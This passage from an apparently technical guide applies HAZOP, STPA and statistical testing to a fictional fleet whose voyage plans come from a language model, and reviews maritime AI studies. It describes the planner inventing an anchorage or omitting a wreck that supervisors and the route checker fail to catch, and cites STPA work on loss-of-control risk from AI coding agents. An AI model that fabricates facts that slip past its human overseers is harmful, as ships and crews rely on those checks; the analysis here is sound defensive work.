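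| Warnings: position | **Other than:** the wreck is in the wrong place. | The planner misreads a coordinate (wrong perception of an input). | The ship strikes the wreck. | None | Extract positions with separate software and compare them. |
| Warnings: dates | **Early:** a closure ends two hours too soon. | The notice uses an unfamiliar time format (distributional shift). | The ship enters a firing range in use. | None | Send unfamiliar formats to a person. |
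| Warnings: content | **As well as:** the list includes a closure that nobody announced. | Invented facts | A longer route and late cargo | The supervisor may notice. | Reject any entry whose serial number is not in the input. |
| Explanation | **Other than:** the text gives a greater depth than the route has. | Invented facts | The supervisor approves a doubtful plan. | Route checker's depth test | Show the supervisor the checker's figures. |
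| Whole plan | **Intermittent:** the same order gives a safe plan one day and an unsafe one the next. | Inconsistent answers to equivalent requests | Tests miss a rare bad plan. | Route checker, for some errors | Run each test order many times. |

Four rows have no existing safeguard, and three of those concern the list of warnings. Going through that list property by property shows the team that the route checker is a weaker control than it first appeared.

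The time row also shows that a plan can pass the checker and still depend on a punctual departure. In the earlier tidal example, a punctual ship has 0.4 metres more water than it needs, and the tide falls by 0.7 metres over the next two hours. If the tide falls steadily, the ship has a little under 70 minutes before the crossing becomes unsafe.

### A wreck missing from the list

Suppose the ship will cross an area where the chart shows a depth of 9.0 metres. A recent warning reports a wreck there with 4.8 metres of water over it, and the planner leaves that warning off its list. The tide will add 0.5 metres.

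| | What the route checker calculates | What the ship meets |
|---|---:|---:|
| Charted or reported depth | 9.0 m | 4.8 m |
| Height of tide | + 0.5 m | + 0.5 m |
| Depth of water | 9.5 m | 5.3 m |
| Draught | − 5.5 m | − 5.5 m |
| Clearance | **4.0 m** | **−0.2 m** |

The checker calculates 2.5 metres more clearance than the operator requires and passes the plan. The supervisor sees a deep-water route and a tidy list of warnings. The ship then strikes the wreck while following its planned track exactly.

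The ship might not hit the wreck on its first voyage. On a tide of 1.6 metres, the water over the wreck is 6.4 metres deep and the ship passes with 0.9 metres to spare. That is less than the required 1.5 metres, so the hazard has occurred, but nobody aboard or ashore would know. Several ships in the fleet could cross the wreck without hitting it before one crossed on a lower tide and hit it, and the company might take the earlier crossings as evidence that the planner worked.

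Matching serial numbers would reveal the missing warning. The team should then continue with the other guide words, because the planner might still list the wreck incorrectly. Applying "part of" shows that the list has fields for position, type and dates but none for depth. Without it, the checker cannot calculate the clearance over a wreck, so it would have to keep ships away from every wreck on the list, including those deep enough to cross.

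If the developer adds a depth field, the team has to examine that too, because in a HAZOP a change that solves one problem normally becomes another part to study. Under the guide word "more", the planner might copy a depth of 4.8 metres as 8.4. The checker would then calculate a clearance of 3.4 metres and pass the plan, and the serial numbers would still match.

### Dealing with free text

The explanation has no obvious equivalent of flow or pressure. The 2016 version of the IEC standard helps a little because it allows qualitative properties as well as quantitative ones, according to a comparison of the two editions by the process-safety company Primatech. The team can therefore choose properties such as whether the explanation agrees with the plan and whether it mentions every reason for a detour.

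It also helps to break the text into separate statements that software or a navigator can check, such as "the least depth is 7.4 metres, at 0310" and "the route passes two miles south of the wreck". The guide word "other than" has a definite meaning for each of these, whereas "the route is safe and avoids all known dangers" is hard to examine.

A more drastic remedy is to have the model write less free text. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* describes an STPA tool in which conventional software creates a slot for every combination the analysis has to cover. The language model must fill each slot or explain why the combination does not apply. Software could do the same for the voyage planner by printing each warning's serial number beside empty fields for its position, type, depth and dates. An omission would leave a visible blank. The planner could still fill in a field wrongly, so this remedy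 handles the guide words "no" and "part of" much better than "other than".

### Looking for causes in the training

The table gives possible reasons why the planner might omit a wreck, but little information about how training could have produced that tendency. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) extends HAZOP to cover this. Its method, HILLS, examines a system at three levels: the whole machine, the steps people took to develop its model, and the inside of the model.

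They tried the method on an underwater vehicle that finds and enters a dock without a pilot. A program detects objects in the vehicle's camera images, and the vehicle uses the results to plan its path. The published analysis covers only perception. One deviation at the level of the whole vehicle was "no action". If the camera briefly sends no data, the vehicle does nothing and the current can push it off course. Possible safeguards included a second guidance system that uses sound.

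At the development level, the parts are activities such as collecting data, labelling images and choosing the training settings. Here "less" and "more" refer to amounts of data, and "part of" refers to an incomplete definition or setting. The researchers traced low accuracy to people labelling images wrongly and to missing or incomplete data. They also added the guide words "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "incapable" (for data that people cannot label) and "perturbed" (for data that an attacker has altered).

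This level could be very useful for the voyage planner. For instance, applying "incomplete" to the training plans could reveal gaps in the navigators' lists of warnings before the developer trained the model, rather than after a firing range had been left out. "Perturbed" would lead analysts to ask who can alter a warning before it reaches the planner.

Analysis inside the model seems much less promising. For the underwater vehicle, the researchers could divide the detection program into blocks with recognisable functions and suggest causes, such as an unsuitable setting that had lost part of the image. But a developer can rarely trace an omitted wreck to a particular layer of a large language model, and may have no access to a closed model's layers. Qi and colleagues allow analysts to stop before this level if they have already found and dealt with all the hazards.

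The case study produced believable causes and safeguards, but Qi and colleagues did not compare it with an ordinary HAZOP of the same vehicle, so it is unclear how many of the causes a normal team would have missed.

In *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems*, Chambers (2025) proposes another set of guide words. Chambers works in the science division of the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, but the proposal is not the regulator's policy. Chambers's example is a self-driving vehicle that carries materials around a factory. For the guide word "misinterpretation", the vehicle mistakes a reflective floor for open space. The other guide words in the published extract are "bias amplification", "overconfidence", "drift" and "generalisation failure".

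Most of these words describe why an output might be wrong. A navigator can picture a ship arriving "late" over a bank on a falling tide, but "drift" does not suggest any particular bad plan. A team that began with words like "drift" could repeat the mistake of listing causes as hazards. These words work better as prompts for the cause column, where "generalisation failure" means much the same as distributional shift. "Overconfidence" is an exception because it directly describes an explanation that presents a guess as a fact.

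Chambers reports that most of the AI-related hazards came from problems with data and algorithms. This is weak evidence about the main sources of danger, because the assessment did not consider hardware faults.

### One cause behind many deviations

Molloy and McDermid's worksheets for lane centring list "incorrect interpretation of camera data" as a possible cause in all 26 rows. An engineer can do little with a cause that broad. Writing "model error" in every row for the voyage planner would be just as unhelpful, which is a good reason to use deviation classes, even rough ones.

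Analysts can give each cause a number, refer to it wherever it applies, and sort the finished table by cause. In the planner's table, invented facts could produce a false depth, a false closure or a false explanation. One set of tests might therefore cover all three. But these deviations could also occur together because they share a cause. If the planner relies on a false depth and repeats it in the explanation, the supervisor may be reassured because the route and the explanation agree.

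Qi and colleagues suggest linking causes, threats and safeguards in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each item has a probability that depends on the items leading to it. They have not worked out how to obtain those probabilities, and the numbers in their example are only illustrative. They also look for links between levels by matching guide words, which works only if the experts choose the same word for the same problem. For one planner, a numbered list of causes is probably enough.

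The work can also take a long time. Twelve properties and 12 guide words give 144 combinations. If the team spends five minutes on each combination in each of three situations, the work takes 36 hours, or nine half-day sessions. The NSW Department of Planning recommends half-day sessions because people find the process tedious over longer periods. Molloy and McDermid would save time by noting when a guide word only repeats an earlier result. For instance, applying "less" to the list of warnings may give the same result as "part of".

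They also propose that the car industry build up shared lists of hazards for common functions, as aircraft makers have done. Makers then extend the list for unusual designs. For example, the Airbus A380's actively steered landing gear added the hazard of landing with the wheels out of line. Companies that operate voyage planners could share a list in the same way, each adding the deviations specific to its base model and coast.

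The team should include the different situations in the analysis, even though leaving them out would save time. Under University of York guidance on self-driving vehicles, analysts identify deviations and then judge each one in the relevant operating scenarios, because the same deviation can be harmless in one and dangerous in another. If the planner delivers a plan 20 minutes late before departure, the ship waits at the quay. If the late plan is a revision to avoid a newly reported wreck, a ship travelling at 12 knots gets four nautical miles closer to the wreck during the delay. Whether it stops depends on what the supervisor knows and when they order it to anchor, neither of which is in the plan.

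## Finding unsafe interactions between model, software and people

STPA covers the decisions that people and software make about the plan, which a HAZOP of the plan does not. Analysts using STPA treat safety as a problem of control, in which a command can be wrong even when every part of the system works. They ask which commands could lead to one of the ship's hazards, who or what gives those commands, and what information each decision relies on.

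Leveson and Thomas give the example of a Tupolev aircraft that landed in Moscow in 2012. Thrust reversers slow an aircraft on the runway but are dangerous in the air, so the design let them deploy only once switches detected weight on the wheels. This landing was soft and in a crosswind, so the switches did not activate. The pilots expected the reversers to deploy as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner. Because the reversers had not deployed, the engines pushed the aircraft forwards until it hit a highway embankment.

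A broken switch could have caused the same accident, and an FMEA might have led engineers to fit a spare. A spare would probably not have helped here, because it would also have sensed too little weight. The problem was that the software and the pilots were both acting on wrong information, since the software's data indicated an aircraft in flight and the pilots thought the reversers were out. Leveson and Thomas call a controller's picture of the situation its *process model*. For a person this is what they believe, and for software it is the data the program holds. Much of STPA involves looking for ways a process model can come to differ from reality.

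An STPA has four steps: defining the losses and hazards, drawing the control structure, identifying unsafe control actions, and working out the *loss scenarios* that explain how those actions could happen.

### Losses, hazards and the control structure

The invented fleet already has its four losses and five hazards, and the last part of the first step is to turn each hazard into a constraint. The first constraint is "the ship must keep at least 1.5 metres of water under its keel". A further constraint is that if the ship breaks the first, somebody or something must detect the shortfall and act before the ship grounds. This wording leaves open who or what acts, because Leveson and Thomas advise against naming a solution this early, when the team may then overlook a better one.

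The control structure is a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. Arrows pointing down stand for commands, and arrows pointing up stand for feedback. An arrow means only that someone can send a command, not that anyone will obey it. In words, the fleet's diagram looks like this:

| Controller | Commands it can give | Information it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor ashore (the ship's master) | Order a plan from the model; approve or reject a plan; order the ship to anchor or hold position | The plan, its explanation and the list of warnings; the route checker's result; the ship's position and faults |
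| Route checker | Block a plan that fails its tests | The plan and list of warnings, both from the model; charts and tide tables |
| Ship's control system | Set the rudder and engine | The approved plan; position, speed and depth from the ship's sensors |
| Model | None | The voyage order, the forecast and the warnings in force |

The model is formally an adviser and has no commands, because its plan does nothing until the supervisor approves it. But if the supervisor approves almost every plan, the model in practice decides where the ship goes, which the diagram does not show. Analysts may therefore disagree about whether a plan is a command or information. Leveson and Thomas think this rarely changes the results, since a team that does not examine a problem as a missing command will find it as missing feedback.

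A fuller diagram would put the operator above the supervisor, because the operator sets deadlines and decides how many ships one person watches. It would also include the developer, who can change the model. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, the hazards of the language-model tool included governing instructions that changed between runs and outputs silently attributed to different model versions. Similarly, the fleet's supervisor could be reading plans from a new version of the planner without knowing it.

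Drawing the diagram already exposes two gaps. The supervisor and the route checker learn about warnings only through the model. The ship measures the depth beneath it, but nothing sends those measurements ashore. A ship that passed safely over the unlisted wreck at high tide would have recorded 4.2 metres less water than the route checker had predicted, and somebody who saw that figure could warn the next ship.

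### Approving a plan and ordering a new one

An unsafe control action is a command, or the absence of one, that leads to a hazard in a particular context. The description must include the context, because approving a plan is not dangerous in itself. The context should be the real situation, not what the supervisor believes, since mistaken beliefs are causes and belong in the fourth step. Analysts ignore existing safeguards at this stage, so they list a bad approval even if the ship would probably detect the problem in time.

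The table takes two of the supervisor's commands through the four types.

| Type | Approving a plan | Ordering a new plan |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The supervisor does not approve a safe revised plan while the ship is heading for a newly reported wreck. | The supervisor does not order a new plan when loading runs so late that the ship will miss the tide at a bank. |
| Given wrongly | The supervisor approves a plan that crosses a firing range in use. | The supervisor orders a plan for a draught of 4.5 metres when the ship draws 5.5. |
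| Badly timed or out of order | The supervisor approves a revised plan after the ship has passed the last safe place to turn. | The supervisor orders a new plan too late for anyone to check it before the ship reaches the wreck. |
| Wrong duration | Does not apply, because approval is a single act. | Does not apply, because the order is a single act. |

The last type applies only to commands that continue over time, such as holding the engine at a certain speed. An approval is given once, but its effect lasts. If the supervisor rightly approves a plan at 1800 and a new warning at 2200 makes the plan unsafe, the approval still stands. Leveson and Thomas deal with a similar case, a switch that turns off an aircraft's brake controller, by examining the opposite command. Here the opposite command is withdrawing approval, which is missing from the control structure. The analysts should add it and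 ask what happens if nobody gives it.

In the first row, the supervisor refuses a safe plan before departure and the cargo arrives late. Late cargo is one of the four losses, but none of the five hazards covers this case. When an unsafe control action leads to none of the listed hazards, the list may be incomplete. The analysts could add a hazard for a ship that stays in port without good reason, or record that they are leaving such delays to the operator. For the invented fleet, they leave the delays to the operator and record that decision.

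Leveson and Thomas maintain that only four types of unsafe control action are possible. An analysis that considers all four can still be incomplete, because each type can occur in many contexts and a team can easily miss some of those contexts.

### A fluent explanation and a short deadline

Analysts build a loss scenario by starting from an unsafe control action and working backwards to its possible causes. The controller may have broken down, its decision rules may be inadequate, another controller may have given it an unsafe instruction, or its process model may be wrong. In the first scenario, the supervisor approves a plan that leaves the ship unable to reach any fallback state.

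Suppose the ship has to leave by 0300 to clear the harbour entrance while there is enough water. At 0215 a warning closes part of the usual route, and the supervisor orders a new plan. The model's new route runs for an hour through a narrow dredged channel. The route checker finds enough water and no conflict with the listed warnings, and passes the plan at 0240. According to the model's explanation, the channel is sheltered and the ship can anchor in a bay to the north if it has to stop. But the model has no charts and has invented the anchorage, and the bay is too shallow for the ship to enter.

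The supervisor has 20 minutes and two other plans waiting, and has seen months of explanations turn out to be right. They approve the plan at 0250. At 0400, halfway along the channel, the ship loses its connection to shore with a tanker close behind. The ship has nowhere safe to go. It slows down, and the tanker hits it.

The supervisor's process model was wrong because they thought the ship could stop if it had to, and the analysts now have to work out why they thought so. No equipment or software measured the distance to a usable anchorage, so the supervisor had only the explanation to rely on. They also misread a correct result, taking "passed" to mean that the route was safe when it meant only that there was enough water and no conflict with a listed warning. The company's procedure set no minimum time for reviewing a plan before approval, and the operator had imposed a deadline; in these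 circumstances, a conscientious person could have made the same decision.

Other analyses of AI systems list similar causes. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applied STPA and two related methods to AI agents that write code inside the company that develops them. It includes *automation bias*, people's tendency to accept a computer's output too readily, among the risks for staff who review the agents' code. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* adds notification fatigue and cognitive strain among people who monitor a language model. In both cases the researchers inferred these causes and did not measure them, so there is reason to ask about a supervisor's workload but not enough evidence to estimate how often a tired supervisor approves a bad plan.

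Inverting the unsafe control action gives the constraint that the supervisor must not approve a plan that takes the ship out of reach of a fallback state. This is correct but of little use, because the supervisor was already trying to avoid that. The scenario leads to a more demanding one:

> An approval may take effect only after the supervisor has had enough time to examine evidence, from a source other than the model, that the ship can reach a fallback state from every leg of the route. If there is not enough time, the ship stays in port or holds position.

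Training the model to write better explanations would not satisfy this constraint. It might make matters worse, because a clearer account of the imaginary anchorage would be more convincing.

### The wreck that the route checker never sees

The second scenario begins when the model leaves a new wreck off its list of warnings, the omission that the HAZOP found. The route checker passes the plan and the supervisor approves it. Nothing aboard then prevents the accident, because the collision-avoidance system detects other vessels but not underwater objects, and the echo sounder measures only the depth directly below.

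Everything except the model worked as its designers intended. The route checker tested the plan against every warning it received, and engineers could test it on its own for years without seeing this problem. The supervisor had reason to feel reassured because the model and the route checker seemed to agree. But the route checker had no independent information about warnings, so it could not independently check the model on them.

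The HAZOP team's remedy was to match the serial numbers on the model's list with those in its input. STPA takes the analysts further back, because they have to ask where each piece of information comes from and how it could fail to arrive. If a fault in the data feed had dropped the warning before it reached the model, the input and the list would have matched perfectly and the wreck would still have been missing. The constraint therefore has to refer to the warnings that the authorities have issued:

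> The route checker must receive every warning in force along the route from a source that does not depend on the model, and must not pass a plan until it has accounted for each warning.

Software could meet part of this by comparing the model's list with the issuing office's list of warnings in force. It would still need a reliable position for each wreck, which the route checker cannot extract from free text.

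STPA also covers correct commands that have no effect. Suppose the supervisor learns of the wreck after departure and approves a safe revised plan, but the connection drops before the plan reaches the ship. If the screen ashore shows the new route as soon as the supervisor approves it, they will think the ship has changed course. The screen should instead show the plan that the ship has confirmed it is following. Delay can also make an otherwise valid command ineffective, as Carlucci and colleagues found with late monitoring.

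### What STPA has found on autonomous ships

Researchers have used STPA on autonomous ships that had not yet been designed. In *A systemic hazard analysis and management process for the concept design phase*, Valdez Banda, Kannos and colleagues (2019) applied a process based on STPA to two ferries planned for the Finnish city of Turku. One was to cross about 100 metres of river, and the other was to travel around 8 kilometres to an island. The researchers could therefore propose safety controls before anyone had decided what to build.

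The disadvantage of starting so early is that analysts have to draw a control structure for a ship that nobody has described. Chaal, Valdez Banda and colleagues (2020) propose a way to do this in *A framework to model the STPA hierarchical control structure*. They first list the functions of an autonomous ship, then place the ship among the authorities and companies that govern shipping, and finally ask experienced crew what information they use for each function and what they do with it. For the navigation function, they questioned two captains, a chief mate, a deck officer and an engineer.

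Based on the seafarers' answers, Chaal and colleagues added one box to the diagram for the lights that signal a ship's actions to other vessels, and another for a check that any newly generated path, such as a turn to avoid another ship, does not lead into shallow water. This check matters for the invented fleet because its route checker is ashore and tests only the plan, so nothing aboard tests the depth along a turn that the collision-avoidance system makes on its own. Chaal and colleagues also could not tell which authority would be responsible for a control centre ashore, so they placed it under the flag state, the port state and the coastal state.

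The structure had not yet been validated when it was published, and five people are a small sample. The framework also assumes that software will take over the functions that people perform now. The approach is a sensible way to collect what navigators know, but it is unlikely to reveal mistakes that a language model would make and a person would not.

*Mitigating Unsafe Control Actions in Autonomous Navigation Systems* (Farokhi, Basnet and Valdez Banda, 2025) studies a ship navigating through ice in the Baltic Sea. It uses sequence diagrams rather than a control structure. These diagrams show messages between parts of a system in the order they occur. A port authority gives clearance, the navigation system requests ice data and scans its surroundings, an icebreaker confirms its help if needed, and a remote operator approves the route. The diagram makes it easy to see that an approval could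 arrive before the ice data it should depend on.

Farokhi and colleagues apply all four types to the remote operator's command "approve navigation plan and monitor", the closest published parallel to the table above. For the duration type, they write that the operator "approves and monitors too-long". Approval and monitoring would be better analyzed separately, because a person can stop monitoring too soon but approval has no duration. They work out causes only for a different action, a failure to request sensor data, so they don't explain why an operator would approve a bad plan. Several of the causes they list, such as "software errors" and "human errors", are too broad to act on. They also report that their approach reduces analysis time, but they did not measure this.

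Voutzoulidis and Tigkas (2026), in *A Parallel STPA–FTA Risk Assessment Framework for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, ran STPA alongside a fault tree for a cargo ship in heavy North Sea traffic, with a control centre ashore. They identified eight hazards and 55 unsafe control actions, 33 by the ship's navigation system and 22 by the control centre. Several concern the transfer of control between the two, such as the ship changing operating mode before the centre is ready to take over. From these they developed five scenarios: an incomplete picture of the traffic, slow communication, a conflict over who is in control, a manoeuvre the ship does not carry out as ordered, and a wrong estimate of collision risk.

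The study cannot show how many dangers each method would have found alone, because the researchers built the branches of the fault tree from the STPA scenarios. The fault tree comes closest to making a separate contribution in its analysis of the sensors and steering gear. These parts give no commands, so they have no unsafe control actions, and their detailed failures appear only in the fault tree. However, two of the STPA scenarios had already identified the general problem.

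The fault tree did make the structure of those failures clearer. For the branch on the ship's picture of its surroundings, Voutzoulidis and Tigkas list eight *minimal cut sets*, the smallest combinations of events enough to cause the accident at the top of the tree. Seven contain a single event, such as a radar failure. A designer would want to know that one fault could be enough, but the tree may exaggerate how much depends on the radar, because the ship also receives position broadcasts from other vessels. The researchers had no reliable failure rates and calculated no probabilities. They checked the results for consistency themselves, without outside experts or simulation.

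### Choosing between STPA, HAZOP and FMEA

Independent comparisons suggest that STPA can take beginners longer than older methods. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (2016), analysts with little or no experience needed more time for STPA than for fault trees or FMEA. *Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis of autonomous boat* (Torkildson, 2018) found that STPA with a security extension could take longer than a method similar to FMEA. Leveson and Thomas's handbook, however, says STPA has proved much less costly than the older methods. In Leveson's comparison at the fertilizer plant, the STPA team was smaller and faster than the HAZOP team. This suggests that skilled analysts may save time, but a company doing its first STPA should not count on it.

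Language models can generate candidate hazards cheaply. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* used GPT-4o to analyse an app that recommends walking trails. The model generated 1,159 hazards from 145 losses for less than two dollars. Under the researchers' supervision, it helped merge these into 50, still far more than the seven to ten that Leveson and Thomas recommend. For a ship, most of the work would be deciding which of the generated hazards were valid.

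Most of the evidence on coverage favours STPA. The analysts in the 2016 experiment identified more kinds of software safety requirement with STPA than with fault trees or FMEA, and Torkildson found that STPA with the security extension helped people identify more hazards. But *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA Safety Analysis Methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2019) applied both methods to the same forward collision avoidance system and got similar results, which contradicts the handbook's report that STPA always finds more. STPA's advantage may be greatest where several people and programs share control, as they do in the invented fleet.

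FMEA is still the natural choice for the echo sounder, the steering gear and the radio link, whose parts wear out in known ways. It is less suited to failures caused by something outside the part that breaks. At the University of Graz, the rudder pedals in a flight simulator kept breaking, although identical pedals lasted in real aircraft. The simulator did not reproduce the slight dip of an aircraft's nose as it stops, so pilots braked harder and longer than necessary. An engineer who looked only at the pedals would probably have fitted stronger ones. It was better to change the software so that pilots could feel the aircraft stop.

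All three methods depend on the people using them. The quality of an FMEA depends on its list of failure modes, and HAZOP needs a clear statement of intent and a team that can imagine departures from it. STPA depends heavily on the control structure diagram. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts working from the same sources would plausibly have drawn different control structures and found different hazards. They describe their results as one defensible application of the method, and see its value partly in making such judgements open to inspection. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) presents a more formal procedure for writing loss scenarios, meant to help beginners who get stuck and to let reviewers find gaps. A simpler precaution for the fleet would be to have two people draw the control structure separately and discuss the differences.

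Carlucci and colleagues decided against using HAZOP for AI coding agents, partly because it assumes parts with a clear design intent. That objection is weaker for a voyage planner, whose team has written down what a good plan should contain, so the fleet has good reason to use both HAZOP and STPA. The analysts can first draw a rough control structure, then use HAZOP to examine what passes along its arrows, and include the deviations they find in STPA's loss scenarios. HAZOP is better for finding that a wreck's depth could change from 4.8 to 8.4 metres, while STPA is better for finding that neither the route checker nor the supervisor could notice the change.

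One method may be enough for a small change. If the model starts to produce an extra field, a HAZOP of that field should cover most of the new dangers. If the operator gives each supervisor twice as many ships, the plans stay the same, so the analysts should return to the STPA. Neither method can show how often the model will leave out a warning, or how often a supervisor will approve the plan anyway.

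## Testing the model and estimating the risk

The analysts now know that the planner could leave a wreck off its list of warnings and that a hurried supervisor could approve the plan. To find out how often either might happen, they need to test for these hazards and run enough tests to reveal a rare failure.

### Turning a hazard into a test

A test needs an input and a rule for deciding whether the output passes. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) contains such a rule for collision avoidance. If a vessel stays in an encounter where it has to give way, it must make the right manoeuvre within a set time and be off the collision course within twice that time. A program can check this condition at every moment of a simulated voyage, so nobody has to judge whether the vessel behaved sensibly.

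For the missing wreck, the rule could be that every warning in the input appears exactly once in the planner's list, with the same serial number and dates, and a position within 0.1 nautical miles of the original. The tester takes an old voyage order, adds an invented warning about a wreck on the usual route, and runs the planner. The right answer is already known because the tester chose the wreck's position. The tester can use the HAZOP table to decide where to hide the warning, for example near the end of a list of 80, or in a notice that uses an unfamiliar format for coordinates. The route checker cannot mark these tests because it takes its warnings from the planner's list, so the marking program has to use the tester's own list.

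A single overall score is a poor substitute for pass-or-fail rules. In *World-Model-Grounded LLM Planning for AUV and ASV Navigation Near Offshore Wind Farms* (2026), a language model lists the manoeuvres for a whole mission, and a second, learned model of the vessel's motion calculates how long each should last by minimising the remaining distance to the goal, plus 0.1 times the path length, plus 100 times a collision term. This is a sensible way to search for a good route, but if the score were used as a test result, its average over 1,000 missions could look good even if three ended in a collision.

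The supervisors need testing too. The operator could slip faulty plans into a simulator session and count how many the supervisors approve, varying the deadline and the number of ships. *Foundation models on the bridge* cites a controlled study in which operators did worse when supervising three vessels than one, and having 20 or 60 seconds to respond also made a difference. People who know that a session is a test will probably read the plans more carefully than usual, so the result would be a best case.

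### The rule of three

Suppose the planner passes every test. If its true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of passing n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual convention is to find the value of p at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and

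p ≈ 3/n

Under the *rule of three*, if n independent tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. The last column of the table applies this bound to the invented fleet, which needs 2,000 plans a year.

| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Unsafe plans a year at that rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 20 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 2 |
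| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.2 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.002 |

The bound is not an estimate of the failure rate. A planner that never fails would pass all 3,000 tests, but one that produces two unsafe plans a year could also pass them with a little luck. The developer cannot tell which planner it has without more tests.

Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million tests. The fleet would need 1,500 years to draw up that many real plans. A computer could run the planner that many times much sooner, but somebody would have to supply three million realistic orders that differ in ways that matter.

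The results are still usable after a few failures, but the upper bound is higher. With one failure, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and with two it becomes 6.3. One failure in 3,000 tests gives an upper bound of about 1.6 in 1,000. If the developer retrains the planner to remove the fault and runs the tests again, the second run needs new orders.

A good planner can also fail a test of this kind. If its true failure rate is one in 3,000, a third of the rate the test is meant to establish, it has a 63% chance of failing at least one of 3,000 tests (1 − e⁻¹). The developer should therefore decide in advance how many failures to allow and make the test longer to compensate. Otherwise the developer will be strongly tempted to explain away the first failure as a fluke.

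### Related tests and the wrong mix of tests

The rule of three assumes that each test is an independent draw from the orders the planner will receive in use. Developers often break this assumption, because the easiest way to get 3,000 tests is to write 100 orders and have software reword each one 30 times. If the planner's success depends only on the order and not on its wording, the developer has effectively run only 100 tests. The upper bound is then 3 in 100, or 60 unsafe plans a year instead of two.

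The truth will usually lie somewhere between these extremes. Survey statisticians use a rough correction for groups of related results:

effective number of tests = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of tests in each group, and r measures how strongly results within a group are correlated, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). With 3,000 tests in groups of 30 and an r of only 0.1, the effective number of tests is 3,000/3.9, or about 770. The bound rises to about 4 in 1,000, or eight unsafe plans a year. A developer whose tests all passed has no failures from which to estimate r, so it has to choose a cautious value.

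The mix of orders matters as much as their number. Suppose 5% of the fleet's orders come with very long lists of warnings, and the planner makes a dangerous omission in 1% of those but never fails otherwise. That would produce one unsafe plan a year. A random sample of 3,000 orders would contain about 150 long lists, and the planner would have a 22% chance of handling them all without a dangerous omission (0.99¹⁵⁰). If the sample came from a quiet month with few warnings in force, it might contain no long lists, and the planner would pass every test.

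The developer can find this weakness with fewer tests by running 500 orders that all have long lists, which would produce about five failures. Reporting that 1% as the planner's overall failure rate would overstate the risk, because such orders make up only 5% of those the fleet receives. The overall rate is 1% of that 5%, or one in 2,000 orders. The developer therefore needs a set of difficult orders for finding failures and a separate random sample of real orders for estimating how often failures will occur.

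### Testing navigation knowledge

Published trials of language models in navigation range from written exams to a few runs on the water. Most used models that have since been surpassed, so the reported error rates are probably out of date, but the trial designs are still instructive.

In *Application of Large Language Models and Assessment of Their Ship-Handling Theory Knowledge*, Pei, He and colleagues (2024) gave 14 language models multiple-choice questions like those in China's theory exam for officers of the watch. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 86% of 814 English questions correctly, and the researchers judged it the only model to pass. It answered about 61% of 706 Chinese questions correctly, below the real exam's pass marks of 70 or 80, depending on the subject. The two sets contained different questions from different websites, so language alone may not explain the gap.

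A smaller result is more relevant to testing a planner. When the researchers kept the questions in Chinese but changed the instructions around them from Chinese to English, the score of Alibaba's Qwen-turbo fell from 60% to 47%. A developer who tested such a model with one set of instructions and deployed it with another would have the wrong score for the deployed model.

MARTIAN is a more recent system, built to run on the modest computers that a ship can carry. Ren, Chen and Weng, of Wuhan University of Technology, describe it in *Deploying Efficient LLM Agents on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, published in the journal *Information*. They fine-tuned a model with 14 billion weights on 21,800 instructions and answers that included step-by-step reasoning. With fine-tuning alone, MARTIAN correctly answered 73.23% of the questions on a bilingual multiple-choice test of an officer's knowledge.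 The score rose to 81.16% when they added *retrieval*, in which software looks up relevant documents and includes passages from them in the model's input.

Retrieval thus removed about three in ten of the errors, which is a good reason to give a planner the documents it needs rather than rely on what it learned in training. But on questions about the collision regulations, the score fell slightly, from 78.53% to 77.36%. Ren and colleagues think the added passages distracted the model from questions that needed logic more than facts. They may be right, but in a test of 500 questions the drop would amount to about six answers, which could easily be chance.

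Exam scores at least measure correct answers, unlike the quality scores that Nguyen and colleagues published for Llamarine. But a multiple-choice exam includes the right answer among its options, while a planner has to produce the whole plan without being shown a version that includes a wreck it left out. Pei and colleagues also found no questions with pictures or videos of traffic, and they did not test ship handling. An analyst could learn little from even a perfect score about how often the model drops a warning from a long list.

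### Navigation-GPT

*Navigation-GPT* goes further and controls a simulated ship. It uses two language models. The developers fine-tuned the smaller one, Qwen2-7B (seven billion weights), with LoRA to recommend manoeuvres. The larger one, Qwen2-72B (72 billion weights), selects what information to collect, runs conventional tools that calculate how close another ship will come and when, and makes the final decision.

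The training data came from 500 ships that researchers at Wuhan University of Technology had recorded in coastal waters. From these records they built 5,000 examples of encounter types and 150,000 scenarios with three ships. Experienced captains refined and validated the recommended manoeuvres in the larger set. Spending one minute on each scenario would have taken 2,500 hours, so they presumably had a quicker way of checking many of them. The recordings covered only 27 kilometres of travel in total, so many of the scenarios must be closely related, and the number 150,000 overstates the variety of the data.

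The developers then simulated ships meeting head-on, crossing and overtaking, as well as three ships converging. Navigation-GPT avoided a collision in every run they describe. In one crossing, the other ship should have given way but did not. Navigation-GPT first held its course, as the regulations require, and then turned away. The other ships kept their course and speed throughout, which makes the task easier in one respect, because a real officer who saw the danger might also turn, possibly in the same direction.

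It is also unclear what counted as a pass. In one head-on encounter, the ships came within 0.16 nautical miles (about 300 metres) of each other, roughly the length of the simulated tanker. The developers describe this as a collision avoided, which is true, but many masters would call it a near miss. Setting a minimum distance before the test would have settled whether this counted as a pass.

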